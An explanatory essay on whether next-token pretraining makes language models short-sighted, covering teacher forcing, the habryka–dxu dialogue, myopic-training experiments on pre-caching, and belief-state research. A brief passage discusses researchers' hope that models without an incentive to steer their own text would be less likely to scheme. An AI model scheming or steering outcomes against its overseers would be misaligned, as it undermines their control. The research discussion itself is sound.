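# Next-token training and long-range planning in language models

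## What does next-token training reward, and why is it called short-sighted?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and a few other words less. To write, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text, for as long as the user likes. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, and people now use them for software, proofs and reports that run to many thousands of words, where a bad choice early on can ruin later pages.

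Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large amount of human text and adjust it to give more probability to each word that came next. No step explicitly requires a plan. Critics therefore call pretraining short-sighted, or myopic, arguing that if only the next word counts, a model gets no evident reward for preparing for later words. Defenders answer that people with plans wrote much of that text, and that predicting their words very well requires some idea of those plans. Both arguments depend on what pretraining measures and how a model gets from a text to a prediction.

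### From text to prediction

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate byte-pair encoding, the usual method of choosing tokens, with the string "abcababc". The most common pair of neighbours is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, which gives "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", and replacing it with e gives "ede". Applied to English, the procedure starts from roughly a hundred characters and ends with a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens or more, in which most common words have their own token. Several paragraphs then come to a few hundred tokens.

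A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Baptista and colleagues give a window of 4,096 tokens, or several pages, for a Llama 2 model, and up to 128,000 for later Llama models. Text that has dropped out of the window doesn't affect the prediction, however important it was.

A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which a stack of layers then revises. Attention lets the hidden state at one position take in information from others. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, give an example in which the sixth layer's hidden state for the word "it" draws heavily on the fifth layer's hidden state for "animal", the noun that "it" refers to. Attention in these models only works backward, so position 50 can draw on positions 1 to 49 but not on position 51. The other main part of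 each layer works on one position at a time (Rose-Hulman, 2025), so attention is the only way within the network for work done at one word to reach a later one.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the current position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model has the same number of successive steps available for the token after "2 + 2 =" as for the first token of a difficult proof. Much of the argument about planning concerns this limit.

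### What the loss measures

Pretraining adjusts the model to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, *Thinking into the Future* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_{\theta}(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model. Each position in the text contributes one term, the penalty for the prediction made there. If the true next token had a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82 (with natural logarithms). If it had 0.08, the penalty is 2.53. The sum runs over a great many positions: Llama 3's developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens.

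The text after the bar in that formula is always the true text. Suppose that after "So long and thanks for" the model puts most of its probability on "the", while the document has "all". The training procedure penalizes the model, discards the wrong guess, and has the model predict the next word from "So long and thanks for all". This method is called teacher forcing. Since every prefix is available in advance, the model can make its predictions for a whole passage in parallel.

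During generation, the model has no true text to work from, so it predicts each token from its own earlier output. It either draws the token at random according to the probabilities or, in the "greedy" variant that *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also describes, always takes the most likely one. A wrong token stays in the context and affects every later prediction. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish generation from training with teacher forcing, because a popular criticism of language models conflates the two. According to that criticism, small errors compound, so that a 1% chance of error at each token becomes a chance of over 86% of at least one error within 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but point out that it applies only to generation. It assumes that the model has already learned to predict each token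 almost perfectly from a correct beginning, and an outer program that checks such a model's output and backtracks might still recover a good plan. Whether teacher forcing teaches accurate prediction in the first place is a separate question.

There is also a popular argument that a system which emits one token at a time cannot be planning, and here elementary probability theory gives an answer. By the chain rule, the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

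$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

In the textbook example "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" after "all" has 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule holds for every distribution over texts, including the texts of a novelist who settles the last chapter before writing the first. For each such distribution, as Bachmann and Nagarajan put it, some next-token predictor exists whose output, sampled token by token, follows exactly that distribution. The form of the output therefore does not rule out planning. (Nor is left-to-right order special. One could equally factorise a text from back to front.)

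The chain rule moves the difficulty into the individual probabilities. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that getting the exact probability of the next token from a distribution over whole texts requires summing over everything that could come after it. Suppose a character in a detective story stoops to pick something up. The exact probability that the next word is "glove" is a total over all the ways the story could then continue, including those in which the glove leads to a conviction. A language model never computes this sum. Instead, its network is trained to approximate the result directly. With enough context, memory and computation, an ideal predictor exists, but training may not find it, and its calculation may not fit into one forward pass.

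The chain rule also shows in what sense the loss is local. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into the sum of penalties given above, so a low loss means that the model gives the whole true text a high probability. Baptista and colleagues derive the objective in this direction, starting from a measure of the distance between the model's distribution over entire sequences and the real one, and breaking it down into one term per token. On that reading, pretraining does reward getting whole texts right, but those texts are other people's, and the model is never rewarded for writing a good passage of its own.

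### One-token and n-token reasoners

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* (2024), habryka and dxu tried to work out what this means for planning. Their dialogue appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the archive of LessWrong (2024) dates it April 22. It began with dxu's note on goals in *dxu's shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the same site. Neither participant claimed to be sure of much, and habryka reported afterwards that they had reached no big conclusion, though he kept one pair of terms from the discussion.

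In habryka's terms, pretraining yields a one-token reasoner, a system optimised for each next token on its own. An n-token reasoner would be optimised for a whole stretch of n tokens that it writes itself. It would still write in order, with each token depending on the ones before, but if n were 100, it would choose each of the first 99 tokens both to be right in its own position and to help make the hundredth right. dxu asked whether a two-token reasoner would just be a one-token reasoner with a bigger vocabulary, for example one of 100 pairs instead of 10 single tokens. habryka said it wouldn't, because the system would still choose the second token in response to the first, and would take that response into account when choosing the first.

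habryka's case for the one-token description rests on teacher forcing. The model's guess at position 40 never becomes part of the text it uses to predict position 41, so training can't credit or blame the guess for what it leads to. He argued that a pretrained transformer (the standard design of language model) will not choose an unlikely token in order to make later tokens easier. One commenter replied that, by the chain rule, sampling from the next-token probabilities amounts to sampling from the model's distribution over whole texts. habryka agreed, but said he had been talking about what training encourages. Another commenter pointed out that errors in later predictions do adjust the computation at earlier positions, a mechanism habryka had partly misdescribed. The one-token claim has two testable parts. The hidden states of a pretrained model should hold little information that is useless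 for the next token but useful for later ones, and the model should not give up probability on the current token to benefit later ones.

Next-token training may also fail to teach a model useful steps that human authors have no reason to write down. If a problem's solution is longer than the context window, the problem statement eventually drops out of the window, and the model no longer has it to work from. The model could restate the problem every few thousand tokens, but habryka thought that a model trained to imitate people would do so only where a person would have had to. People seldom do, since they can remember the problem or look it up. He made the same point about long addition. A model that cannot add two long numbers within one forward pass could gain extra steps by first writing intermediate tokens, but it has no reason to do so if the documents in its training data don't contain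 them.

People get feedback on long stretches of thinking and learn to avoid the habits that lead them astray, but the text they publish shows little of this. habryka described a mind as moving from one state to the next by some rule. In this picture, a system trained on those states would learn real long-chained reasoning, but a language model is trained on none of them. Its training text leaves out the hour the writer spent stuck and the internet search between two words, and the model can change its own situation only by appending a token. dxu recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had said something similar, that these models learn from the "shadows" of our thoughts. habryka concluded that pretraining will never correct a habit that throws the model off course during a task. One can test this claim by choosing a move that would help a model but rarely appears in human text,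 and counting how often a model with only pretraining makes it.

habryka did not think the gap would be hard to close. For a move as simple as restating the problem he guessed that "a few hundred to a thousand" examples of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results, might be enough. He was also fairly sympathetic to the idea that whatever machinery a model has built for predicting the next token could be turned to the pursuit of a whole task with little extra training, though he could not say why it should transfer. dxu readily agreed about the reinforcement learning, and drew a different moral from it. If so little training brings out a dangerous ability, people will certainly do that training, and one may as well say that the pretrained model had the ability all along. This was before OpenAI's o1. dxu later described that model as part of a general turn toward reinforcement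 learning on written-out reasoning, so the claims about pretraining alone now apply to one stage of a longer process.

habryka predicted that models trained without optimisation over many tokens "do not meaningfully get more dangerous" when they get a longer context to think in. Any planning in their output would be a weak and incidental by-product of following the structure of human text. With such optimisation, he expected "quite different cognition". An experiment could easily compare these predictions by letting two models reason at length, one only pretrained and the other a copy also trained on whole stretches of its own output, and measuring how much each gains.

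It is harder to say what the second model's training should reward, and habryka admitted that he had not thought very hard about the loss. He suggested letting the model write whole sentences and penalising differences from the true text character by character, or generating the plausible two-token continuations and scoring the pairs jointly. A commenter objected that joint scoring can favour repetitive text. After "Once upon a time, there was a", the OpenAI model davinci-002 continued with 32 tokens about a little girl with a very special gift, and their log-probabilities added up to −35.3. Thirty-two repetitions of "a" added up to −23.5, which makes that exact string more than 100,000 times as probable. The first "a" has a log-probability of −9.32, but it makes the later ones so predictable that the last ones have log-probabilities of about −0.05 each. The repeated string is therefore an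 example of picking a bad token for the sake of later ones. habryka replied that his proposal would still use the real document as the standard, so a row of a's would be the wrong answer.

### dxu's replies

dxu had some doubts about language models too, among them that they might be bad at moving between the details of a problem and the whole of it. But the argument from the one-token loss seemed to dxu to neglect the data. The next token in a real document often depends on something thousands of tokens back, so a model cannot predict it well without connecting distant parts of a text. On this view the loss is local in form only. The matching test is to see how much worse the predictions get when the distant text is missing.

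dxu's main reply in the dialogue uses the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Its network takes a position and outputs probabilities for the next move in one forward pass. During training, a search procedure uses these probabilities to examine 800 positions reachable from the current one and produces better probabilities, which the network then learns to reproduce. The training target covers only the next move, but because it came from a search, dxu expected the network to contain something recognisable as looking ahead. dxu argued that the same should be true of a model that learns from the output of human planners, because it has to model the plan to predict them well. habryka accepted that a model could develop a rough approximation of the process behind its data, but kept stressing that everything must happen within a single forward pass. dxu answered that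 a brain can't compute very much in half a second either, and that people reason at length by building each thought on the last.

dxu imagined a model trained on text written by a superintelligence, and argued that it would have to search within a forward pass to have any chance of imitating the author. habryka agreed, and thought this made things worse, because the model itself would have to be superintelligent well before its output resembled the author's. dxu replied that a model trained on human text should then reach human-level intelligence internally before it could successfully mirror our writing. habryka answered that "intelligence" stops being a single quantity at this point. He expected many of the model's abilities, such as recalling memorised facts, to be far above the human level while others lagged. An experimenter can test the underlying idea on a smaller scale by training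 a network only on the moves of a known planner and looking inside it for moves that the planner has not made yet.

dxu also used AlphaZero to argue that reasoning learned at one length should extend to longer ones. AlphaZero's network learned only from searches of 800 positions, but its moves keep improving when the search runs longer in play. dxu compared this with NAND gates, simple logic circuits that can be combined to compute any function, and thought it would be strange for a model to learn reasoning that works well up to some length and then stops working. habryka agreed that he would expect the skill to extend further if models had learned to reason over 2,048 tokens, but he believed they had learned to reason over only one.

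dxu then asked for a prediction that would distinguish their views. If today's models are one-token reasoners, shouldn't there be tasks that people can do but no language model of any size can? habryka did not predict this, because he thought any human task could in principle fit into a single forward pass, though the pass might have to be extremely long. The prediction about thinking time is therefore the more useful test, since it implies that a bigger forward pass should help a pretrained model and more tokens should not.

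### Rules about the path, reasoning from the outcome

The note that started the conversation was about when a system needs goals. One can direct a system's behaviour by setting rules for the path, such as "take the centre square if it is free", or by stating the outcome and letting the system find a path to it. In tic-tac-toe, a short list of rules is enough for perfect play. As the path gets longer, the number of possible paths grows very quickly, and it becomes hard to write useful rules that don't derive from a much simpler description of the outcome. dxu uses the term "goal representation" for what a system has when the outcome is easier to specify than the equivalent constraints on the path. Beyond some point, reasoning from the outcome works better than following rules, unless it takes too much computation. In practice, dxu expects systems to combine rules of thumb for judging intermediate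 states with a search for ways to reach them, and counts this mixture as goal-directed.

Later in the dialogue, dxu described the distinction in terms of time, which can be measured. Reasoning from the outcome takes longer the further away the goal is, because there are more steps to look through, while applying a rule about the path takes the same time at any distance. Every forward pass takes roughly constant time, so from the outside it looks like rule-following. But a large network may be able to consider states several steps ahead within one pass, if something in its training rewards this.

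In April 2024, habryka was puzzled by how far models had got with training that, on his account, amounted to rules about the path. Five years earlier, he would have put the crossover point well before International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Models were not yet solving those problems, but he guessed that they soon would, and they were already writing working code. He took this as some evidence against dxu's picture, at least if he was right about how little optimisation over many tokens those models had received.

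## Do later words shape the computation done at earlier ones?

habryka's one-token description rests on teacher forcing, which keeps a model's own guesses out of the text it learns from. But the model also computes hidden states at each position, and later positions read those through attention. If training adjusts these hidden states to improve the later predictions, then pretraining rewards a kind of preparation, even though each term in the loss concerns a single token. A short calculation shows that it does. How much difference this makes to a real model is harder to say, and the experiments don't fully agree.

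### How an error reaches earlier positions

Training uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter (adjustable number) in the model changes. Each training step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model uses the same parameters, θ, at every position. To find where the gradient comes from, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) imagine in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that each position has its own copy of θ, with θ₁ at the first, θ₂ at the second and so on.

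Attention only works backward, so the penalty at position j, written ℓⱼ, depends on copies 1 to j and on none of the later ones. Now make all the copies equal again. A change in θ changes every copy at once, so the gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients for the separate copies. The copy at position i affects its own penalty and all the later ones:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_j)\Big|_{\theta_1=\dots=\theta_n=\theta}$$

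The terms with j = i train each position to make its own prediction. The terms with j after i use the error at a later position to change the computation at an earlier one. With i = 3 and j = 10, for example, the term gives the change to the computation at the third token that would most improve the prediction at the tenth. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but these counts don't measure the size of the terms. Training adds all the terms together. If a change at position 3 makes the prediction there a little worse and thirty later predictions a little better, the total loss can fall, in which case training will make the change.

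The influence can also pass through intermediate positions. Position 7 may attend to position 3, and position 10 may then attend to position 7, so the term for 3 and 10 is itself a sum over all such routes.

Each layer of a model reads the previous layer's hidden states at every earlier position in the context window, whether a token is 5 or 5,000 places back. The gradient returns along the same connections, so it reaches all of these positions too. The restriction is on depth. What a model computes in its fourth layer at one position can enter a later position only from the fifth layer on. No later position reads the last layer's output, so anything a model prepares for later must be computed before that layer. habryka and dxu described a different limit in the original version of their dialogue, which commenters corrected. habryka had recalled that a model with N layers could use only the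 first N − M layers of the computation done M tokens earlier. Under that rule, a 12-layer model could use nothing computed more than a dozen tokens back.

habryka withdrew the claim and put the point about teacher forcing in its place. That point matters for whether training can favour a word for its effects, but it leaves the route through the hidden states open. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay that separates several meanings of the word, accordingly concludes that pretraining is not "cognitively myopic", which would mean that the model gives no consideration to the future at all.

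### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A gradient can exist without having much effect. Earlier researchers could partly predict upcoming tokens from a model's hidden state at a single position, and Wu and colleagues describe two possible explanations, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is irrelevant to the next token but useful for later ones. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes to predict the next token that also happen to help with later predictions.

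Suppose a text runs "Sam had 37 apples and bought 48 more, which made". A model that adds the two numbers at the word "more", where the next token is only a comma, is pre-caching. If the model has only recognised a school arithmetic problem, which helps it predict almost every word, later positions that use this information are following breadcrumbs. In both cases, a researcher would find information about later words in the hidden state at "more". Only pre-caching depends on the gradient terms with j after i, so Wu and colleagues removed those terms and measured how much performance the model lost.

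They define a myopic model as one in which each position does the best it can for its own prediction, taking the work at earlier positions as given. Because all positions share their parameters, the definition has to refer to itself. The parameters θ̃ are myopic if

$$\tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde{\theta},\dots,\tilde{\theta},\theta)$$

Here θ̃ is used at all earlier positions and θ only at the current one, and no other choice of θ would lower the loss. (Minimising over all positions together would again reward preparation.) The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best unrestricted model. It depends on both architecture and data, since a text in which every useful feature is immediately useful would have no gap for any model.

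A small gap could mean that a myopic model gains and loses little, or that it gains and loses a lot and the two nearly cancel out. It gains at each position because it can use all its capacity to predict the next word, and it loses because earlier positions have done no computation in preparation for later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also estimated the gain separately, calling it the local myopia bonus. It is the improvement in current predictions when the past hidden states still come from an ordinary model but the current position no longer has to compute anything for later positions.

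### Cutting the gradients

To train a myopic model, Wu and colleagues changed the attention step. Attention normally turns the hidden state at each earlier position into a key, which determines how much weight that position gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Myopic training instead forms the keys and values from copies of the earlier hidden states, which it treats as constants when computing gradients. The rest of the forward pass is unchanged.

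The cut leaves the model's predictions with its present parameters unchanged, but limits which computations each error can adjust during training. Training on an error at position 10 can still improve how position 10 reads position 3, including the parameters that turn hidden states into keys and values, but it can't adjust the computation that produced the hidden states at position 3. Wu and colleagues prove that this training leads to a myopic model in the sense defined above if the loss satisfies certain conditions, among them that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss doesn't have that shape, so for real models the proof gives a reason to expect the method to work, but doesn't guarantee it.

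Their first test was an artificial task in which preparing for later outputs should help. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number x and the result of a biased coin toss. It must output x on tails, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions on heads. Computing sin(10x) when x arrives doesn't help with the current output, but a two-layer model that does so in its first layer can add up ten finished values in its second. A model that hasn't computed the sines in advance must compute all ten from the raw numbers in a single layer.

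Wu and colleagues trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences for each of four coins. The table gives the loss divided by the probability of heads. A model that always outputs zero gets 1.26.

| Probability of heads | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The myopic models hardly improve on guessing zero, and with a coin that always lands heads they don't improve at all. The most surprising result is in the row for the rarest heads, where a given sine has only about a 10% chance of affecting any output, yet the ordinary model still learns to compute it every time. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by fitting linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the hidden states. After the first layer, the probes could recover the current position's sine but not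 those of earlier positions, and after the second they could recover all ten earlier ones as well. The numbers x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relation, so the probes can't have derived the sines from x.

So a transformer will learn to pre-cache when the task requires it. A second experiment, on multiplying whole numbers, also found signs that ordinary models use pre-caching to do computation at filler tokens, which carry no information of their own. It was still unclear whether ordinary text requires pre-caching too.

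### The cost on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from scratch on 4.6 million text passages of 64 tokens each. The average loss per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the estimated myopia gap was 0.12. A baseline model of the same design, trained to predict each token from only the one before it, had a loss of 5.33.

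By this measure, access to earlier positions reduces loss by about 2.05 in total, and the myopic model keeps 94% of that reduction even though none of its positions were trained to help another. The local myopia bonus is even smaller. A model whose past hidden states came from a frozen ordinary model reached a loss of 3.26, so ordinary training gives up only about 0.02 on current predictions to improve later ones. This is arguably a tiny violation of the second part of habryka's claim, that a pretrained model won't sacrifice probability on the current token. It comes from dividing limited capacity between tasks, not from picking a worse word on purpose.

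Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size, but a difference of 0.12 is arguably not negligible. It means that the ordinary model gives the true next token about 13% more probability on (geometric) average, and developers work hard for smaller gains. For a rough sense of scale, *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests the effect of blocking gradients between groups of layers, so that each group learns only from its own prediction of the next token. In a 125-million-parameter model, dividing the layers into four such groups raised the loss by 0.074 to 0.132, depending on the design. The data and training differ too much for a close comparison, but blocking gradients between positions seems to raise the loss about as much as blocking them between groups of layers.

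The gap between the models also changes with position in the text, which the average doesn't show. Wu and colleagues ran both GPT-2 models over a long sample from a collection of books and plotted the loss by position. The myopic model does better at the very beginning, where a model has had few earlier tokens at which to prepare anything, but it quickly falls behind as the preceding text gets longer. A gap measured over 64 tokens, which is only a few sentences, may well understate the gap for a model that reads whole documents.

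Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of models that share a design and range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with each increase in size, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible in the largest model. This may be because larger networks have capacity left over after predicting the next word.

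Unlike the GPT-2 runs, the Pythia runs all began with models that had already been through ordinary pretraining, because the 10 million short passages were too few to train the larger models from scratch. Such a model may already pre-cache, and if some of that pre-caching survives the short additional myopic training, the measured gap is too small. But a model that depends on prepared information and then loses it might need much longer training to learn other methods, in which case the gap is too large. Either effect could vary with model size. The upward trend is good evidence that larger models make more use of pre-caching, but one can't confidently extrapolate it to present-day models.

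### Where the training signal comes from

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a much larger gap in a much smaller model. They trained four-layer models on 64-token extracts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the loss averaged 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times what Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, and it doesn't fit neatly with the idea that small models do little pre-caching.

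Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the model has formed the keys and values, one step later than Wu and colleagues do, so later errors can't improve even how a position labels and passes on what it has already computed. This stricter rule probably explains part of the difference in results, and the simpler stories, shallower network and short training may explain more of it. Nobody has run both versions on the same model, so the size of the gap on ordinary text is quite uncertain.

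Rofin and colleagues also looked at what the myopic models had failed to learn. They could read parts of speech and grammatical relations from the hidden states about equally well with or without pre-caching, which makes sense because grammar helps predict the very next word. But in the middle layers of the ordinary model, the signal from later predictions contributed more than the signal from the next token to a feature that tracked how far into the original story an extract came from.

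To make such comparisons, they divided the training signal for a hidden state into three parts. The direct part comes from the prediction made at the same position, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that read the hidden state. The shared part doesn't pass through that hidden state, and exists because the model uses the same parameters at every position. If a feature is useful for predicting the next word at position 50, training adjusts the parameters to compute it, and those parameters are also used at position 20, where the feature may have no immediate use. This complicates the choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs, because a position can hold information that is useless for the next token even though training never rewarded that position for providing it to later predictions.

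They used the board game Othello to examine the parts separately. They trained a six-layer model to predict legal moves in random games, then compared occupied squares where flipping the piece would change which moves are legal next with squares where it would make no difference until later in the game. The direct signal helped the model represent the first kind of square, but its effect on the second kind was indistinguishable from zero. The model still learned the second kind to some extent, helped by the pre-cached signal and, to a greater degree, by shared parameters. These results come from a single training run and varied a good deal from one part of the game to another.

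Shared parameters aren't always enough, however. In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, a model reads ten random symbols and must then produce the symbol that most often followed "A" among them. The natural solution takes two steps of attention. Each position first marks whether the symbol before it was "A", and a later position then collects the marked symbols. While the random symbols are still arriving, the mark doesn't help predict the next one. Ordinary models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time, and myopic models 76%. On an easier task that needs only one step of attention, finding the most common symbol overall, the myopic models did almost as well as the ordinary ones. A myopic model therefore misses whole classes of multi-step procedures, unless the early steps also help predict the next symbol.

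Retraining a large model for every such question would be too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an indirect test on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They switched off one feature of the hidden state at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. For most features the two effects did not differ hugely, but for a feature active at class and method definitions in code, the effect on later tokens was more than 13,000 times as large. This is plausible, because opening a definition commits the programmer to things that may come much later. Features connected with code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common among those with the highest and the lowest ratios of later to immediate effect.

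They then asked whether the features with mostly delayed effects are the ones that reveal upcoming words. They trained a linear formula to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the hidden state, and found that it relied less on these features than on the others. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the look-ahead other researchers had found comes from breadcrumbs, not implicit planning. It is good evidence about that kind of look-ahead, but a linear formula that outputs a word can only use information stored in a form close to words. The information that a bracket is still open, for example, could be very important to the later text and yet contribute nothing to the formula. The test also provides little evidence about the planned words that researchers have since found in hidden states of other models, some more than five tokens ahead.

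### What a perfect predictor has to remember

There is a theoretical reason to expect a model trained only to predict the next token to contain information about the distant future. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) draw this reason from computational mechanics, a branch of mathematics that studies the limits of prediction. They suppose that the text comes from a source with hidden states, and ask what an ideal observer must keep track of.

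One of their examples is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Somebody who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next. The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities for the three possibilities, and each new digit changes it according to Bayes' rule:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

η is the old belief state and η′ is the new one. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while producing the digit x. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

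Suppose the first two digits are 01. Only one starting point allows this, so the random digit must come next, with equal chances of 0 and 1. If the first two digits are 10, the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next, and the chances are equal again, so the prediction for the next digit is the same. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 after 01, while after 10 it is 1 with probability ¾. An observer who treated the two beginnings as the same would predict the next digit just as well, but would make worse predictions one step later.

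In general, optimal next-token prediction requires distinguishing any two pasts that imply different futures, however far off the difference lies. This is a theorem for recurrent networks, whose only record of the past is the single state they carry forward. Shai and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis for transformers, because a transformer can look at the earlier text again. If it failed to distinguish 01 from 10 when it first read them, it could still distinguish them one digit later. For the pre-caching argument, this means the theory shows that the information must remain available, but not that the model must work it out early. Early computation becomes necessary only when the remaining layers are too few to do all the work later, as in the task with the ten sines.

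Still, the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained did represent these distinctions early. Their best test uses a source that produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this source can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the model's hidden states to the correct belief states. Distances between the mapped states closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The model therefore distinguished belief states even when they gave the same next-bit prediction.

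Shai and colleagues found the full pattern of belief states only when they combined the hidden states of all the layers. This would be expected if the last layer keeps mainly information useful for the next prediction. The belief states of another source form an intricate fractal, and the same fractal gradually appeared in the hidden states during training. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to the inputs as a check, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure hadn't created it.

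These experiments can't distinguish pre-caching from the effects of shared parameters. A bit that is useless for the next prediction at one position may be essential for it at another, and a model that learned to record the bit where it is needed would record it at the other position too. Shai and colleagues showed that information about belief states is present in the model, but did not establish that the model uses it to update its predictions.

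These sources are also much simpler than language. They have three to five hidden states and an alphabet of two or three symbols, and the models came close to optimal prediction, which no model of English does. Shai and colleagues note that for natural text a full belief state would need more dimensions than a model's hidden state has. A real model would have to compress it and lose some distinctions. Training most strongly favors keeping distinctions that improve many predictions, so a detail in chapter one that matters only to a single sentence in chapter twenty may well be among the first lost.

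## Does training favour a word for what it makes possible later?

Pretraining can reward hidden computation that only helps many tokens later, but habryka's one-token claim is also about the choice of words. A poet may accept a slightly worse word in the first line because it is easier to rhyme with in the third. If pretraining rewarded choices like that, a language model would have an incentive to steer its own text. Some AI safety researchers hoped for models without this incentive, since a system that gains nothing from influencing its future seems less likely to scheme. Pretraining mostly doesn't create the incentive, and a calculation with two words shows why. What the models learn to imitate and the training that comes afterwards are bigger problems for the researchers' hope.

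### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People who argue about whether language models are myopic often mean different things by the word. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings. The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum on 25 July 2023 under janus's name, although it also thanks janus as a reviewer and credits GPT-4 with most of the wording.

A system has cognitive myopia if it doesn't consider the future at all. Pretraining discourages this, because the future is often useful for predicting the present. To predict the next move in a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent will reply. English grammar has humbler cases, such as the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a word that hasn't come yet. A forum commenter described an orange predator from India to GPT-3 and stopped just before the article, and GPT-3 favoured "a", as in "a tiger". For a clever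 orange ape from Indonesia it was split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and went on to "orangutan" either way. (Plenty of published text has "a orangutan", so the split may be a fair prediction.)

A system has value myopia if only the present step counts for it, which for a language model means only the accuracy of the next prediction. Pretraining isn't quite like this either, because errors in later predictions also adjust earlier computation. According to the post, a model will therefore give up some accuracy on the next token to gain more on later ones. In the comments, the machine learning researcher David Krueger asked whether this would be true even with unlimited capacity. Caspar Oesterheld, another commenter, thought not. He thought the model gives up accuracy only because several predictions compete for the same limited computation.

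Consequence-blindness means choosing an output without regard to its effect on what comes next. Pretraining on human text is consequence-blind because the text is already written, so the model's predictions can't change it. A model can still look ahead, and can even do computation that helps it predict later words, but it has no incentive to pick a word that makes the rest of the text easier to predict.

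### Which errors train which parts

Oesterheld illustrated the difference between value myopia and consequence-blindness with a toy model. The training data are triplets (x, z₁, z₂), and the task is to predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. The model has three parts:

$$y = f(x), \qquad \hat{z}_1 = g_1(y), \qquad \hat{z}_2 = g_2(y, z_1)$$

The hats mark predictions. The function f turns x into an internal representation, y, which both predictions use. Sharing f may be more efficient than using two separate models, each of which would have to compute its own representation of x. As in teacher forcing, g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce errors on z₁, and f and g₂ to reduce errors on z₂.

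Let x be a whole number, z₁ the Fibonacci number at position x and z₂ the next one. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, so 34 and 55 lead to 89. Suppose that g₁ is large enough to compute these numbers from scratch and g₂ is not. For x = 10, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, so that g₂ would only have to add the 34 in the decimals to 55. Training won't produce this trick, because g₂ never receives g₁'s output during training and the error on z₂ isn't used to adjust g₁. The extra decimals only make g₁'s own answer slightly wrong, so training removes them.

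In another of Oesterheld's examples, z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in a complicated way when z₁ is 1. Predicting 0 too often with g₁ would not make g₂'s task easier, because z₁ comes from the data and the number of hard cases would stay the same.

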